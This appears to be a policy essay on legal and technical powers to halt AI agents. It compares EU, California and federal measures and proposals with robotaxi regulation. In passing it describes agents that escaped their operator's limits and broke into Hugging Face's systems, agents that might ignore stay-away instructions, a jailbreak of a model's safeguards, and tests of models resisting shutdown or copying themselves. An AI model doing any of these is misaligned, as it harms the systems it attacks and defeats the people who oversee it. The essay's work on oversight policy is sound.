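In other respects, agents are easier to halt than cars. They carry no passengers and need no tow trucks, and a provider can refuse thousands of requests within seconds. An operator can rehearse a halt on a copy of its system, whereas a robotaxi company would need a closed road and many cars.

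Reid and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets as a model for handling failures that spread from one company's systems to another's. A version for agents would have to work across many platforms at once, and no standards body has brought the companies together to build one. They add that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other companies' agents.

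## Legal powers to halt AI agents

California requires robotaxi operators to have a permit before their driverless cars can carry passengers, and it can limit or withdraw that permit. Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a permit to run a fleet of AI agents, so officials who want to halt a fleet need another legal power. How useful that power is depends on who may order the halt, what they may halt, how fast it happens, whose information they rely on, and how anyone checks that the agents have stopped.

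### Agents under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define "agent", but it still covers agents, often under two sets of rules. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the agent is an "AI system", and the rules for it depend on the job it does. The language model inside it comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. The agent and the model may belong to different companies with different duties.

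Agents that screen job applications or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act. The Act's main requirement for coding agents is transparency, even though they can run programs and change a company's software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were more like coding agents than recruitment agents, so the strictest rules would probably not have applied to them.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar control, but the person who presses it works for the company using the agent. Article 26(5) requires that company to suspend the system when it has reason to think there may be a risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, consider this duty absolute, whereas most of the Act's duties on users require only appropriate care. The duty still depends on the company noticing a problem.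 Reed and colleagues warn that regulation can discourage companies from looking, because close monitoring produces evidence against them, while a company that barely monitors its agents can plausibly claim ignorance.

Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

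If national authorities find that an AI system presents a risk, Article 79 allows them to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. They can set a much shorter deadline, which would be wise because an agent that takes ten actions a minute would take about 300,000 in three weeks.

The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Articles 91 to 93, which let it demand information from a provider, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This last power is the one in the Act most like suspending a robotaxi fleet, because every agent in the EU that runs on the model could lose it at once. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

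These powers suit an investigation better than an emergency. The Commission would normally ask for documents first, evaluate the model if those weren't enough, and perhaps hold talks with the provider before requesting a restriction. It doesn't appear to have restricted any model so far. According to Nannini and colleagues, its AI Office had not published guidance on agents as of early 2026.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so the exemption probably covers it.

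### State laws in California and New York

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", ending the training and operation of every copy they controlled. They would also have had to specify in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill didn't let officials order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

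Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might later switch off. Lawmakers had already limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. This weakened her objection, but it also meant downloaded copies could keep running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting. This objection applies well to agents, since a cheap model with an administrator's password can do more damage than an expensive one without it. Two years later, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety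 plans* (2026).

California's main law on advanced models is now SB 53, passed in 2025. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that doesn't comply, but the emergency office has no power to halt the model involved.

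SB 53 probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Most of its definition of a critical incident concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the agents caused none of these. The public might not have learned much from a report anyway, because the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law.

Newsom has since signed two laws about checking AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The laws should give the state better information, but California still has no authority to shut down a model immediately, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns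 of dangerous AI models* reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but doesn't let officials order a halt.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government has used export law at least once to force a company to withdraw leading AI models. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

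The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order had lasted 18 days. The government was worried about what people could do with the models, not about runaway agents, but any agent that ran on either model would also have lost access to it.

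The provider halted the fleet very soon after the order, which shows how quickly a whole fleet can be stopped when the provider cooperates. But the Commerce Department's order reached much further than intended, cutting off Americans as well as the foreign nationals it was aimed at. California's DMV, by contrast, could take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways and leave them on other streets.

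The evidence came from what the government called a trusted partner. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it knew the company well but wasn't an independent evaluator.

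The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company it needs a licence from that moment on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

A more basic problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best argument for treating access as an export is probably distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined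 engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore makes a strong case that access alone isn't a release.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. He suggests some dangerous outputs might themselves count as controlled technology. But Commerce's letter restricted the models, not particular outputs, so this argument would support only a narrower order. The government withdrew the order a week after a company sued over it on 23 June, so the courts may never settle the question.

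In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary's public account doesn't mention an independent test of whether the original problem was gone.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives no official the power to halt anything.

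Companies sometimes comply with a request anyway. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI delayed the full launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the government picking the customers". Cruise similarly agreed to halve its fleet in 2023. Such requests work as long as the company has reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

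The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security formal power to order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

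The bill would probably not have covered the attack that came just before it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers do use, but the testing exclusion might have covered those too.

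The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, it could exempt a new model for its first year, because the model has no revenue from the previous year. Congress could fix this by counting the whole company's revenue.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, but a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the penalty might not be enough to make it switch off its main product.

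As of late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January. Other bills are pending. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later a House member introduced a bill with the same name.

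Congress could also limit how states regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk. In November, one sponsor published a summary of a revision that would keep stricter state laws, but no revised text had followed when Broadband Breakfast reported on it.

### California's shutdown plan

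In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed an emergency shutdown power after consulting four outside experts. State officials could order a halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger has passed, UA.News reports.

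The state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't act, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Companies would have to prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check these preparations, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the plan, models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

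It would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies.

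| Power | Who can order a halt | What stops | How fast | Whose information | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk agents, from December 2027 | The company using the agent | That agent | No fixed limit | The company's monitoring | The company's logs |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | A model's availability in the EU | No fixed limit | The provider's documents and the Commission's evaluation | Further evaluation |
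| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | The developer's reports | Penalties for not reporting |
| Export order of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Two models | Within hours | Amazon | No published test |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One system, wholly or partly | Not specified in published summaries | The company's reports | Daily penalties |
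| California's plan (proposed) | State officials | As little as will remove the threat | Immediately | The developer's reports and licensed auditors | Independent tests of the shutdown procedure |

California's plan has the best answers in the table, but its threshold is very high. State law defines a catastrophic risk as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare portal both fell far below that. Officials might have argued that OpenAI was losing control of its agents, but they would have needed compelling evidence, and OpenAI itself didn't know about the attack until it was over. For smaller incidents, the state would have no power comparable to the DMV's power to restrict one part of a robotaxi service.

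The plan isn't law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is a slow way to stop an agent.

A proposed California ballot initiative would create something closer to a robotaxi permit. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission would issue annual certifications to AI companies and could modify or revoke them. It could also issue emergency orders and, in some cases, delay an expansion of a system's capabilities. Annual certification would give officials a permission they could withdraw and give companies a reason to share information before an emergency.

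### Supervising agents while they run

A shutdown power is of little use if the regulator learns of a problem too late. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft partly funded, argue that reviewing failures afterwards doesn't work well for agents. An agent may not repeat its behaviour and can't reliably explain it, so a past failure is a poor guide to the next one. They want regulation to be active instead of reactive.

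The argument goes a little too far. Agents that share a model can behave very similarly, as hundreds did on OpenAI's unauthorized message board, so a careful review of one failure can reveal a lot about the others. Reed and colleagues partly recognize this when they warn that financial agents trained on similar data could adopt the same strategy without any agreement between their owners, and move a market before anyone reacts.

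They also describe the danger of many firms relying on a few model providers. A British parliamentary committee has recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the end of 2026. These tests could include a halt, in which a regulator asks each bank to show what it would do if its model provider refused every request for a day.

Some companies already sell finer controls than most of the bills describe. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The company claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If that is true, a law could reasonably require controls at several levels.

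Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with valid authorization. Such chips would make a halt harder to evade, but a failure of the authorization system would also stop agents that are working properly, just as a server failure can stop robotaxis.

### The case against a shutdown power

Officials can be wrong about the danger. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has weaknesses that need patching, and that the June order treated an ordinary one as a national security crisis. It quotes a security researcher who had seen the findings and thought Amazon's testers had asked the model the same questions any normal defender would ask. CEPA, a think tank, adds that the order came without warning and hurt people using the models to defend computers.

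A mistaken halt can be very expensive. Suppose 10,000 businesses depend on a model and each loses $1,000 for every hour without it. A one-day halt costs them $240 million. If the halt were certain to prevent a $1 billion disaster, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster without it were above 24%. If officials could prevent the same disaster by blocking only the model's web access, at a tenth of the cost, the threshold would fall to 2.4%. This is a good reason to prefer graded measures, and California's plan is right to require the least restrictive one.

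The losses wouldn't fall evenly. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. Some services can't safely stop at all. The Washington Examiner column *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a mandatory switch would itself bring disaster. That seems exaggerated if the provider has rehearsed the halt and customers have planned for it, but it is more plausible if the switch is badly protected, because an attacker who gained control of it could stop thousands of businesses at once.

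A government might also use the power against a company it dislikes. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a company in that position would have good reason to suspect it. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

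Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Commerce acted on a technical claim that Anthropic disputed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes Commerce for choosing the "least answerable instrument it had". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would trigger the switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

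These objections apply most strongly to an order like the one in June, which had no published standard, no independent assessment and no graded option, and less strongly to a power that has all three. But in a real emergency, officials would have to act before an assessment was finished. The best compromise seems to be to let an order take effect at once and give the company a quick court hearing, provided the first order is as narrow as possible.

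Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, an AI security company, doubts that a universal kill switch is possible and compares it to shutting down the internet. He told IT Brew, in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, that organisations should control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. He is right that no order can reach every copy of every model, but the June order did reach every customer of two important models.

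### An emergency line for agents

None of these laws or bills would give Hugging Face a phone number to call while someone else's agents were inside its systems. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. ControlAI wants governments to have kill switches for catastrophes. Nobody seems to have proposed a version of California's 30-second line or geofencing directive for AI agents, but the robotaxi rules suggest what each version would need.

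An emergency line works only if the caller knows whom to call. Each agent's requests would have to carry an identifier that can be traced to its operator, or a public register would have to match internet addresses to emergency numbers. The person who answers would need the authority and the tools to halt the agent and its sub-agents and disable its credentials. The law should also limit how long the agents can take to stop, which California's robotaxi rule does not do.

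The equivalent of a geofencing directive for AI agents could be more useful, because the sender doesn't need to know who runs the agents. Hugging Face could have told every large AI company to keep its agents away from Hugging Face's servers. Each company would then have blocked those addresses and searched its records for agents that had already connected. OpenAI might have found its agents several days sooner in July.

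The block would have to be outside the agent's control. A robotaxi's software normally follows an instruction to leave an area, but the agents in July had already escaped the limits OpenAI had set, and such agents might ignore an operator's instruction to stay away. The directive would have to go to model providers as well as the companies that run the harnesses. Criminals who run a downloaded model would ignore the directive, so the victim would still have to secure its own systems.

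False directives would be a serious risk. If a shop receives 2,000 orders an hour and agents place a tenth of them, it could lose 200 orders an hour if a rival sent a false directive in its name. But it is easier to verify that someone owns a website than that a caller is a police officer. The operator could ask the sender to publish a code on the site, as internet companies already do to confirm ownership. That wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the site, so each directive should also expire after a few hours unless the owner renews it.

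Checking compliance would be easier than with robotaxis in one respect, because investigators could use the victim's own records, rather than the operator's report, to see whether the connections had stopped. Those records wouldn't show whether the same agents had moved on to someone else's servers.
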